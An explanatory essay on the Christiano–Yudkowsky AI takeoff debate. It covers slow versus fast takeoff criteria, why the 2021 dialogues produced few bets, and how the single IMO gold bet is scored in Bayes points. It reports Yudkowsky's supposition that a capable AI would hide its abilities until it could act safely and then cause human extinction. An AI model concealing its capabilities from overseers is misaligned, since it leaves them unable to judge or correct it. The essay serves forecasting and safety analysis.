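# Scoring vague predictions in the AI takeoff debate

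## What did each side of the takeoff debate predict?

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the likely course of AI, describes it more loosely as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long this period will last and how much warning it will give. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). These categories don't specify what would show that a takeoff had happened, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for this are generally ambiguous.

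The *gradualist view* is that takeoff will be continuous, with weaker AI systems transforming the economy before much stronger ones exist. Its main advocate is Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The *discontinuity view* is that the decisive gain in ability will come abruptly, with little warning in economic data. Its main advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a plain-language summary of the dispute, describes the abrupt gain as a phase change. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky years before Christiano did. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, joined the later conversations.

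The speed of takeoff affects what people should do now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) explains that a gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. If takeoff were sudden, the methods for making AI safe would have to be ready beforehand, because the conventional view would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived.

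### The exchanges in order

- **2008.** Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a small AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. People often call this the FOOM debate, after Yudkowsky's word for an AI's explosive self-improvement.
- **24 February 2018.** Christiano published a blog post, *Takeoff speeds*, with a numerical definition of slow takeoff.
- **2018 to 2021.** Yudkowsky's side published no full reply. In the thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, one of his colleagues explained that the silence did not mean agreement; they had other work and a view with many parts to set out.
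- **14 September 2021.** Yudkowsky went through the 2018 post line by line on the chat platform Discord, and then argued with Christiano until after midnight. In a follow-up, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how to forecast AI. MIRI published these and related conversations from November 2021.
- **4 April 2022.** Alexander published his summary. By then Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on a single bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

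### Christiano's criterion

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also predicted that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

Output that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)ⁿ, so it doubles in *n* years when *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. For the companion claim's eight-year and two-year doublings, the rates are about 9% and 41%. Alexander put the doubling time of world output in 2022 at roughly 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. So Christiano was predicting four years of growth averaging six or seven times the normal rate before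 output doubled in a single year.

The average is a bit misleading, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as humans do, since the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much as humans. Over those four years the total therefore rises from about 1.01 to 2, which is just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. With human output held flat, growth in the four years is roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. The statistics would therefore look normal until about three years before the first one-year doubling began.

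If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the same arithmetic would imply a fast takeoff. The first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as humans. Over the previous four years, AI would have added only about 12% to the total, so no four-year doubling would come first. Strictly, the criterion measures speed, so even a continuous curve can fail it if it is steep enough.

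Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would already change the world nearly as much. In 2021, he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If an AI could improve itself past everyone else in a day, then years earlier there would have been an AI that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have been the one to take off.

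Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so a fast takeoff would count against him, but he had not ruled it out. On a question based on Christiano's criterion, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance at the time of Alexander's summary, about four points lower than before the debate.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano's post had described the opposing view as one where growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In the September conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He mainly expected that growth "stays at 5%/year" until everybody dies within seconds, with no year of 3,000% growth. He gave the 5% from memory and later said he would want to check it, but a small error would matter little, since output growing at 5% still takes about 14 years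 to double. He was willing to argue on Christiano's terms if an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. In that case, he said, it was "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

Part of his argument is about the economy and would hold even if AI improved smoothly. Regulators, slow adoption and bureaucracy keep useful inventions from raising economic output. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so a faster designer would change little. Translation software could become flawless without removing the legal barriers to trade and migration. But such barriers would not stop an AI from killing everyone. He also expected a sufficiently capable AI to hide what it could do until it could act safely, so its abilities would not show up in the data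 either.

The other part is about how ability grows. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off 0.999 more on average but grows without limit if it sets off 1.001. A tiny difference between reactors can therefore lead to completely different outcomes. His favourite historical example was the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

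Christiano replied to the chimpanzee analogy that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He expected AI companies to leave few such gaps, because they will be trying to make their systems useful throughout development. Yudkowsky conceded that this should change the shape of the curve somewhat. But he thought the human case still proved that small changes in design can produce very wide abilities, and that Christiano had given no reason to think this would not happen with AI. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy should not count for much, and he thought the claim of a hidden, sudden jump in ability needed more positive evidence than Yudkowsky had offered.

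"Takeoff" can refer to two different things. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world increases. Christiano's criterion measures impact, so if regulation kept AI out of most of the economy until the end, his prediction would fail even if capabilities improved as steadily as he expects.

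### Where the two futures look alike

| Stage | Christiano's slow takeoff | Yudkowsky's main expectation | Can an observer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well before human-level AI | AI gets steadily more useful; world output grows at its usual rate | Impressive systems appear, sometimes suddenly; world output grows at its usual rate | **Not from growth figures** |
| The last few years before it | AI earns and attracts trillions of dollars and speeds up AI research; output doubles in four years | Growth stays near trend; a powerful prototype may exist that few people use | Yes, if Christiano is right |
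| Around human level | AI doubles the pace of AI research, then doubles it again in perhaps six months, then three | AI crosses a threshold and goes from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month, or an hour | Yes, but perhaps only briefly |
| Far beyond human level | Output doubles within a year | The world ends abruptly | Nobody is left to check, if Yudkowsky is right |

Alexander summarized the problem as "these worlds look the same until you are dead", which is slightly too strong. If Christiano is right, growth should pull away from trend while people are still alive to see it, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, growth will look unremarkable until everyone is dead.

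The first row is hard to score because both men expected normal growth there, so neither deserves credit for predicting it. Normal growth would begin to favour Yudkowsky only once AI was within a few years of surpassing humans, and an observer would first have to know that AI was that close. The tripling example adds to the difficulty, since growth can look ordinary until quite late even on Christiano's path.

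### "Slow" does not mean late

In his post, Christiano said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, because weaker systems are already changing things before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. Newcomers tend to hear "slow takeoff" as a claim that powerful AI is a long way off, so *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* urges people to say "smooth" or "soft" instead.

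A gradual takeoff can still be fast in the everyday sense. Alexander returned to this point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), about a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Takeoff in Davidson's model is gradual, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with superintelligence roughly a year later. Alexander added that a gradual curve laid over a sudden one is higher at every point.

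Yudkowsky thought the word "sooner" was a cheat. It is accurate if both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects they predict also come later, measured from 2021. On the graph he considered correct, the slow line starts rising a little before the fast line peaks, and peaks after it. Each man's graph depends on what he holds fixed, so a reader who wants to know when AI will matter needs separate predictions about dates.

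But the two questions are not fully independent. Christiano said he would count his prediction as wrong if a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) appeared in 2025, because important assumptions behind the prediction would have failed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for a link in the other direction, with a slow takeoff more likely if artificial general intelligence comes soon than if it comes late.

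### Predictions that both sides could check

A *resolvable prediction* is one whose terms are clear enough that both sides would agree whether it came true. Much of the 2018 post does not qualify. Christiano wrote, for example, that by the time the most capable AI arrives, "crazy stuff" will already be happening and everybody will probably be in a panic about it. Yudkowsky asked whether the world had freaked out about Covid. In one sense it obviously had, but regulators had still worked at their usual slow pace. When the phrase "things feel crazy" came up again, Yudkowsky suggested it might mean people privately wondering whether he had been right. Christiano had in mind Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, so the two could disagree about whether the same year had been crazy.

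Later in the conversation, Christiano predicted that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to bring about. This was a much better prediction to score because it included a number and economists already publish the figure. Yudkowsky wanted an exception for recovery years, since growth could reach 10% on paper after a pandemic had held the previous year's growth to zero. With that exception, both men could check the result against the same data. Yudkowsky said that if the growth clearly came from AI, he would feel fairly good about conceding that it looked like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. Christiano immediately noticed that he could win in any year that growth reached 10%, while Yudkowsky could win only once the world had ended.

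## Why did the 2021 dialogues produce so few bets?

The 10% growth figure was one of about a dozen possible bets that Christiano, Yudkowsky and Cotra discussed in September 2021. None led to a bet at the time, even though Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything.

Christiano wanted bets because he disagreed with Yudkowsky about the past. In his comments on the 2018 post, included in the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that the post would convince the same sort of people who had believed Hanson in 2008. Three systems had since surprised those people: AlphaGo, which beat top Go professionals; GPT-3, a language model; and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. As far as Christiano could tell, Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020, and he wanted bets about 2025 on the record so that it would be easier to see afterwards who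 had been right. Yudkowsky asked Christiano which bets he thought they would disagree on.

### Both men extrapolated the same lines

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this on 21 September, Christiano told Yudkowsky to pick any quantity or yes-or-no question, and said he would forecast it by extending the trend. Yudkowsky said that any superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) could do that, and that he could get the same answer by asking one. If Christiano predicted that Moore's law would hold for three more years, Yudkowsky would predict it too, because he knew nothing special about computer chips.

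Cotra thought there had to be a disagreement somewhere before the end, since Yudkowsky expected the superforecasters to be badly wrong eventually, but he couldn't find one. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he hadn't disagreed at the time, although he became nervous as the match approached. So he wouldn't have bet on one of his own main examples of an event that surprised gradualists.

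Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction, that the time between AI first managing a task and AI passing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano was enthusiastic and asked for a domain. He offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest on which the two later made their only bet. But Yudkowsky expected somebody to collect the historical data and find that the times were shrinking, which would give Christiano a trend to extrapolate.

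In a third conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the problem, and Yudkowsky acted out how the negotiation would go. He points to the shrinking times, and an imaginary Christiano admires the trend and bets that it will continue. Yudkowsky protests, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", because he thinks Christiano's theory should lead Christiano to predict a constant time. The imaginary Christiano replies that he gets to be a superforecaster and follow trends, so they make no bet.

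I think this is a real difficulty for both men. It would be silly for either to ignore data out of loyalty to a theory, but once he has used the data, an observer can learn little from a correct forecast about whether the theory was any good. Yudkowsky suggested that betting would be easier if he and Christiano couldn't look at the graphs and knew only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011. They would also need to know very little about the field, which he admitted was hard to arrange.

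Each man also thought that the present fit his own view, so each wanted the other to make the bold prediction. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, trains and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was predicting something more like nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky would instead say that AI will resemble all the other technologies, and that takeoff will be hard for that reason. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had a narrow picture of an orderly world and wanted him to use it to make a forecast that no ordinary superforecaster would make, but Christiano didn't think his picture was narrow.

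One possible way round this was for Yudkowsky to adopt superforecasters' numbers and for Christiano to bet against them, since Christiano expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would give Christiano some credit for beating them even where he had no opinion of his own. But when Yudkowsky asked for examples, Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters made public bets on such topics. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had joined the chat, suggested the AI tournament on Metaculus, but the conversation then moved on.

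### Money or ability

Christiano usually wanted to measure spending, revenue or cost, while Yudkowsky cared about what an AI could do. The clearest example is their attempt to bet on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In the first conversation, they agreed that it was a much better demonstration than anything before it. Christiano expected its revenue to rise quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

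Yudkowsky thought he might bet on anything other than the path Christiano described. Christiano wouldn't accept those terms, because he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money, though a big jump in value would surprise him. So Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky should win if it looked "jumpier", and asked how they could quantify this.

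They then noticed two reasons why income was a bad measure. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt Codex slowly, which would smooth the income from Codex even if its abilities jumped. Yudkowsky added that companies selling similar tools might earn much less than the tools were worth, and that better technology might not change this. Both problems would hide the jumps Yudkowsky needed to win.

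By the end of the evening, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. This removed most of the easy tests. Profit had been the only general way to judge whether an advance mattered without arguing about each case, and Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him.

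Technical measures didn't help much either. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the amount of computation needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be a cool thing to measure, but he didn't see how it was relevant to anything important, and he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of real AI progress would even be. A week later Christiano explained that he liked betting on numbers because the two of them would probably disagree about any given one. "I don't think I know numbers," Yudkowsky replied. Christiano acknowledged that such bets might just reward whoever knew more about the industry in question.

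### Bets that pay only at the end

Yudkowsky could win the growth bet only when the world ended, so he looked for an earlier test. On 21 September he asked Christiano for the least impressive thing that couldn't happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano said he ruled out only things that would themselves have caused the doubling. He expected to name something like fully automated factories that build more such factories within a year, and he expected Yudkowsky to call this obvious. Yudkowsky agreed that he would.

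A Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both, had the same problem. Christiano thought no AI would pass a competently run test before the four-year doubling. Yudkowsky thought none would pass before the end of the world, and he didn't expect the doubling to come first. Both men therefore expected AI to fail the test while life remained normal.

Yudkowsky was more successful at naming things that would count in Christiano's favor. If Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could duplicate itself, including the mining and chip production, or if fairly good programmers were earning $20 million a year, Yudkowsky would say they were living in the "Paulverse", his name for the world as Christiano describes it. But Christiano's view didn't require either to happen soon, so Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet against him if they didn't.

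Betting money made the asymmetry worse. Christiano said that if they bet dollars instead of only credibility, he would have to consider how much a dollar was worth in each possible future. He already owned shares in AI companies, so he would profit from the gradual boom he expected. Yudkowsky had little use for money won just before the world ended, and wanted credibility while there was still "a year or two left on the timeline" for people to act on it.

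### Cotra's basket of trends

Cotra proposed a sensible way to bet earlier. Researchers can plot how well language models of different sizes do on a benchmark such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and extend the trend to predict how a larger model will do. She suggested choosing several benchmarks and betting on whether more than an agreed number of these trends would break upward within two or three years. She also offered to find someone to do the legwork.

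The basket of trends suited Yudkowsky's view. He couldn't have said in 2015 that Go in particular would break its trend, but he thought such breaks happen more often than Christiano expected. The day before, he had asked to buy "options on a portfolio of trends" from Christiano at a low price. Christiano had said he would bet with anyone who gave him a way to quantify how much was breaking upward.

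A bet on a basket of benchmarks can distinguish the two views better than a bet on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives each benchmark's trend a 10% chance of breaking and Yudkowsky gives it 30%. If they bet on a single benchmark and its trend breaks, that result was three times as probable on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least three breaks is about 7% on Christiano's figure and 62% on Yudkowsky's, a ratio of almost nine to one. The advantage shrinks if one good idea raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and it disappears if all the scores always rise together.

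In the third conversation, Yudkowsky gave Christiano and colleagues several reasons to doubt that betting on breaks in trends would work. He was nervous about how Christiano would define "break". He expected both of them to estimate the number of breaks from past data, which would make their probabilities converge again. He also thought benchmark trends were especially likely to continue, because researchers work to raise the scores whether or not the underlying ability improves. He expected people's own sense of a system's intelligence to be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

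The problem with the definition looks solvable. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have agreed, for instance, that a trend breaks when a model does as well as the old trend predicts for a model ten times its size. Christiano had already said that an improvement of roughly this size on tasks that looked economically valuable would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But nobody wrote down a rule. Yudkowsky expected that they would end up with the same probabilities, but this was a guess, since they never negotiated, and he admitted that he might be "overly gloomy".

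Yudkowsky's worry about benchmarks is harder to answer. If the things people can measure are also the least likely to improve suddenly, a set of benchmarks favors Christiano from the start.

Even a past event with plenty of data could be hard to score. On 21 September, Christiano and colleagues discussed how far AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had been ahead of the trend in computer Go. Christiano first estimated about five or six years. He then redid the calculation in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and progress had been about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress and was 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for faster hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences, he lowered the figure to seven to nine years, and later settled on ten. He was candid about evidence against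 his own side, but his estimate of this one trend break had still roughly doubled.

### A machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The next possibility came from Yudkowsky, who could imagine a machine proving the Riemann Hypothesis well before AI had much effect on the economy. The hypothesis, unproved since 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought a proof would be mostly irrelevant to Christiano's story, in which AI advances by making money and attracting investment. But he was wary of the example, because existing techniques might turn out to be unusually well suited to the problem while remaining far from general intelligence.

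Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the hypothesis before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky might put the chance above 90%. If so, the result would have been quite informative. At 90%, a proof coming first would have been 2.7 times as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, and growth coming first would have been nearly seven times as probable on Christiano's.

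But Yudkowsky didn't accept 90%. He was confident that 7% growth wouldn't come before the end of the world, but much less confident that the proof would, and he wasn't sure he was above 50% on it. After questioning himself further, he gave "maybe 65%" if there was a relatively long time left, and 40% if there were only about five years. He explained that the faster things moved, the less likely anyone was to get around to proving this particular theorem, or to announce the proof if they did.

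This meant the world could also end before either the proof or the growth, and then nobody could settle the bet. On Yudkowsky's actual figures, a proof coming first would be at most about 1.2 to 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. That is fairly weak evidence, and the two men might have to wait decades for it.

He also hesitated because, over a long enough period, growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. If the bet required AI to be the cause, somebody would have to judge whether it was. Before betting even at 80%, he wanted Shulman or a superforecaster to estimate when growth would reach 7% without much help from AI. He asked whether one in three was Christiano's real probability or only an upper limit.

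In the end, Yudkowsky asked Christiano only to agree that a proof of the hypothesis before 7% growth sounded more like Yudkowsky's world. Christiano said that order wouldn't surprise him much. He put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the sequence of useful things AI might learn to do, and 7% growth fairly close to the end, which left plenty of time for the proof to come first. As of October 2026, there is no accepted proof of the hypothesis and no sustained world growth near 7%.

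### An innovation worth four times the compute

The two men had disagreed from the beginning about whether AI needed another big idea. Christiano thought that making systems like GPT-3 larger, with modest adjustments, would probably be enough. Yudkowsky expected at least one major change in architecture, the basic design of the network. On 21 September he offered to say whether a proposed change was large or small, and Christiano gave him some examples:

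- **Looking things up in a database instead of using the transformer's attention mechanism.** Borderline. It would be large if it let the model use a hundred times as much text at once.
- **Layers that solve optimization problems internally.** Large.
- **Carrying information over from earlier text and reusing the same weights in every layer.** Small compared with an existing design called Transformer-XL, though Transformer-XL had itself been a large change.
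- **Random internal choices trained by reinforcement.** It sounded large.
- **Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input.** He was tempted to say small, but thought it was in some sense quite a large departure.

By these standards, Christiano observed, large changes were already happening more than once a year, so both men could expect plenty of them. Yudkowsky replied that a large change usually brings only a small improvement. He also preferred not to tell people which ideas he thought were important, because he didn't want the decisive innovation to happen.

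A better question was how much an innovation improved results. In the third conversation, Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever idea improved results more than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky thought he was extremely likely to win a bet against this. He asked whether transformers, the design behind GPT-3, would have qualified in the year they came out.

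Christiano thought they probably wouldn't have. He then checked the translation results in the original paper and found gains of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. A few days earlier he had said that the older design, with continued improvement, was only about three times worse than transformers at modelling language. So the same innovation passed the test easily on one measure and failed it on another.

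Christiano said the paper was evidence against his view and that the size of the gain still surprised him. Yudkowsky suggested having someone check the figure, even though it helped his case. But Christiano kept his prediction. He had claimed that large gains become rarer as a field attracts more people and money, not that they were impossible, and he thought transformers had been a smaller jump than earlier breakthroughs.

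The bet was difficult to write down because Yudkowsky and Christiano would have had to decide which fields were crowded enough to count. AlphaFold was a point against Christiano, but he wasn't sure how many people had seriously worked on protein folding before. They would also have had to decide what counted as a single innovation. Yudkowsky asked about one idea followed by six months of engineering, and about an idea that looked only slightly better at first but was worth ten times the compute a couple of years later.

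Choosing a comparison was another obstacle. A bet could require a new method to match an old result with a tenth of the compute, or to get a new result that the old method couldn't reach with ten times more. The first test is much harder, and Christiano preferred it because passing it would surprise him more. It also meant that nobody would need to train an enormous model just to settle the bet. But researchers often compare their work with the best system of a year or two earlier, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would release the necessary data for expensive models.

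He tested the terms on a hypothetical translation program. In his example, DeepMind releases the program in 2023 and shows that it matches the previous best result with a twelfth of the compute, but the older system is a year out of date and lacks an unrelated improvement. Christiano said he could do without the graph if other groups had been working on the same task. Yudkowsky pointed out that they would then have trouble measuring the gain.

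Christiano and Yudkowsky did get fairly close to a bet. Christiano agreed that it would be a significant strike against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another AI laboratory owned by the same parent company, by a factor of ten in compute on translation the following year. Yudkowsky said he was becoming optimistic that they knew what it would mean for Christiano to be wrong. But they set no odds. The discussion turned to whether AI laboratories had to be profitable before Christiano's theory could be tested, and then Christiano had to leave, saying they should follow up in the future.

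### Time and stamina

The participants failed to agree on some bets because they were tired. The conversation on 21 September lasted almost eight hours and ended in the middle of the discussion about architecture, when Yudkowsky apologized that he was running out of energy. During the next conversation, he left for lunch feeling "sort of burned and harried" after taking questions from several people at once.

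Yudkowsky had suggested an easier alternative, in which he and Christiano would talk informally about where AI was going over the next three years and somebody would review the conversation afterwards. If one of them gave a thumbs-up to the other's prediction, it wouldn't count for either side. Cotra wanted the predictions in a spreadsheet because Discord logs are annoying to read and hard to score. Yudkowsky expected the spreadsheet to take a lot of work and never get made. Christiano thought a conversation would be about as good, though he noted that they might both look back on it and think they had been right.

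### Who owed whom a prediction?

Christiano said he had offered to bet on anything largely out of frustration, because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality had surprised people like Christiano. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought this kind of reasoning was "garbage empirically", Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where it would fail. Christiano was also willing to accept that they agreed about everything observable and disagreed only about AGI (artificial general intelligence), but then neither of them could claim a better record.

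Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were trying to bet too early, because they hadn't yet located their disagreement. He wanted to begin with the final days, where their expectations clearly differed, and work backwards to something they could observe sooner. He had also named events that would make him think he was living in Christiano's world, including a model that cost $10 trillion to train, and he thought Christiano owed him a list of events that would point to Yudkowsky's.

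I think Christiano is right about the track record. Someone who says a rival theory keeps failing has to say where it will fail next, or at least stop counting past surprises as evidence for his own. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said he was trying to soften his claim to something more like a report that when he tried Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it explained the past badly.

The complaint that Christiano still owed Yudkowsky an answer is less fair. Christiano had already said that he would worry if AI looked very capable but added little value, or if the industry as a whole grew slowly. When Yudkowsky asked again, Christiano added two more examples: a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what the company had spent on research, and AI that could replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. These answers were vague, and Christiano admitted that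 the earlier ones would be hard to turn into bets, but they were the kind of answer Yudkowsky had asked for.

Yudkowsky had a better case about the order in which they did things. Open offers to bet on any number failed because he had no numbers to offer. The four-times-compute test came up only after Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him doubt his own view, and it came closer than the other proposals to distinguishing their views. They had found a real disagreement about how AI would progress in the next few years, but they stopped before agreeing on how to measure it.

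## What are Bayes points, and how many did the one agreed bet award?

In November 2021, two months after those conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they clearly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 two companies announced AI systems that had reached the gold-medal standard, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. How much credit he deserves depends on how one counts *Bayes points*, the informal credit that people in this debate give to whoever assigned a higher probability than a rival did to something that happened.

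### From odds to bits

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a person's mind. Suppose an observer is unsure whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is the better guide, and then an event E happens. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

P(Yudkowsky | E) / P(Christiano | E) = P(Yudkowsky) / P(Christiano) × P(E | Yudkowsky) / P(E | Christiano)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the observer's odds after seeing E. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the observer's odds before seeing E. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability Yudkowsky assigned to E divided by the probability Christiano assigned to it. For the gold medal, this ratio is 16/8, or 2.

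If an observer had trusted Christiano three times as much as Yudkowsky, the Yudkowsky-to-Christiano odds would go from 1:3 to 2:3, raising Yudkowsky's share of the trust from 25% to 40%. An observer who had trusted them equally would end at 2:1, or 67% for Yudkowsky. The medal doubles the odds for both observers, although they still disagree.

The likelihood ratios of independent events multiply. Most people find adding easier, so they take the base-2 logarithm of each ratio and express credit in *bits*. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 1 is no credit. The credit is also the difference between the two forecasters' scores, where each score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

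| What happens | Christiano's score | Yudkowsky's score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 | log₂ 0.16 = −2.64 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | log₂ 0.92 = −0.12 | log₂ 0.84 = −0.25 | 0.13 bit to Christiano |

A perfect forecaster would score zero. Both men scored badly on the gold medal because they had thought it unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have scored −1, well above either man's score.

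Both men should have been happy with the terms. Christiano stood to lose almost eight times as much as he could win, but he thought he was more than eleven times as likely to win as to lose. He could expect to gain about 0.04 bit if his own 8% was right, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bit if his own 16% was right. Neither had reason to expect this one bet to teach anybody very much.

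The logarithm also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Some simpler rules don't have this property. If forecasters earned points equal to the probability they had given to the actual outcome, someone who believed 8% would expect 0.85 points for announcing 8% and 0.92 for announcing zero. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who announced zero would suffer an infinite loss if the event happened.

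### The terms of the bet

The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and students work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025), whose AI systems later attempted the problems.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). An AI had to win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, within the students' time limits, and its makers had to have built it before the contest. He took these conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Bronze or silver would earn Yudkowsky nothing. Christiano thought those results much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%, and said they wouldn't surprise him.

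Yudkowsky's side of the bet was less precise. He had said "at least 16%" and wanted to look into the matter before going higher. The Grand Challenge also required the AI's makers to release its code before the contest began. Yudkowsky considered this a foolish obstacle, so he stood by his figure for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which differs slightly from the event Christiano was forecasting.

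Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two if an AI won gold. He therefore asked Yudkowsky to name a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would get more credit if no AI won. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 bits if none did. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

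Christiano later recalled on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, that his first reaction had been that 2025 was totally out of reach. He then spent a few hours looking at old problems and medal thresholds, and raised his estimate a lot within the same week. He had seen no new AI progress in that time, so he didn't think the change had much to do with forecasting AI. He attributed his first reaction to a habit of overrating the difficulty of familiar tasks, and to Yudkowsky choosing the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with. If Christiano had published 1% instead of 8%, he would have lost four bits on the gold instead of one.

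He also wrote down what he would conclude from a gold medal:

- His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, because a gold would suggest that the limits on takeoff are engineering effort and "sociological facts", with less of a role for smooth gains from scaling up machine learning.
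- Yudkowsky would get one bit of "epistemic credit".
- He would take more seriously Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict, and would suspect that his own error bars were too narrow.

Few people in this debate have committed to such precise numbers. Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% means going from odds of 3:7 to even odds, a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Combined with his overall 8% chance of a gold, this implies that he gave a gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and just under 6% if it wasn't. Because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, four contests without a gold should have lowered his 30% to about 28%.

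### Silver in 2024

The first serious test came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) reported that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of the 29 needed for gold.

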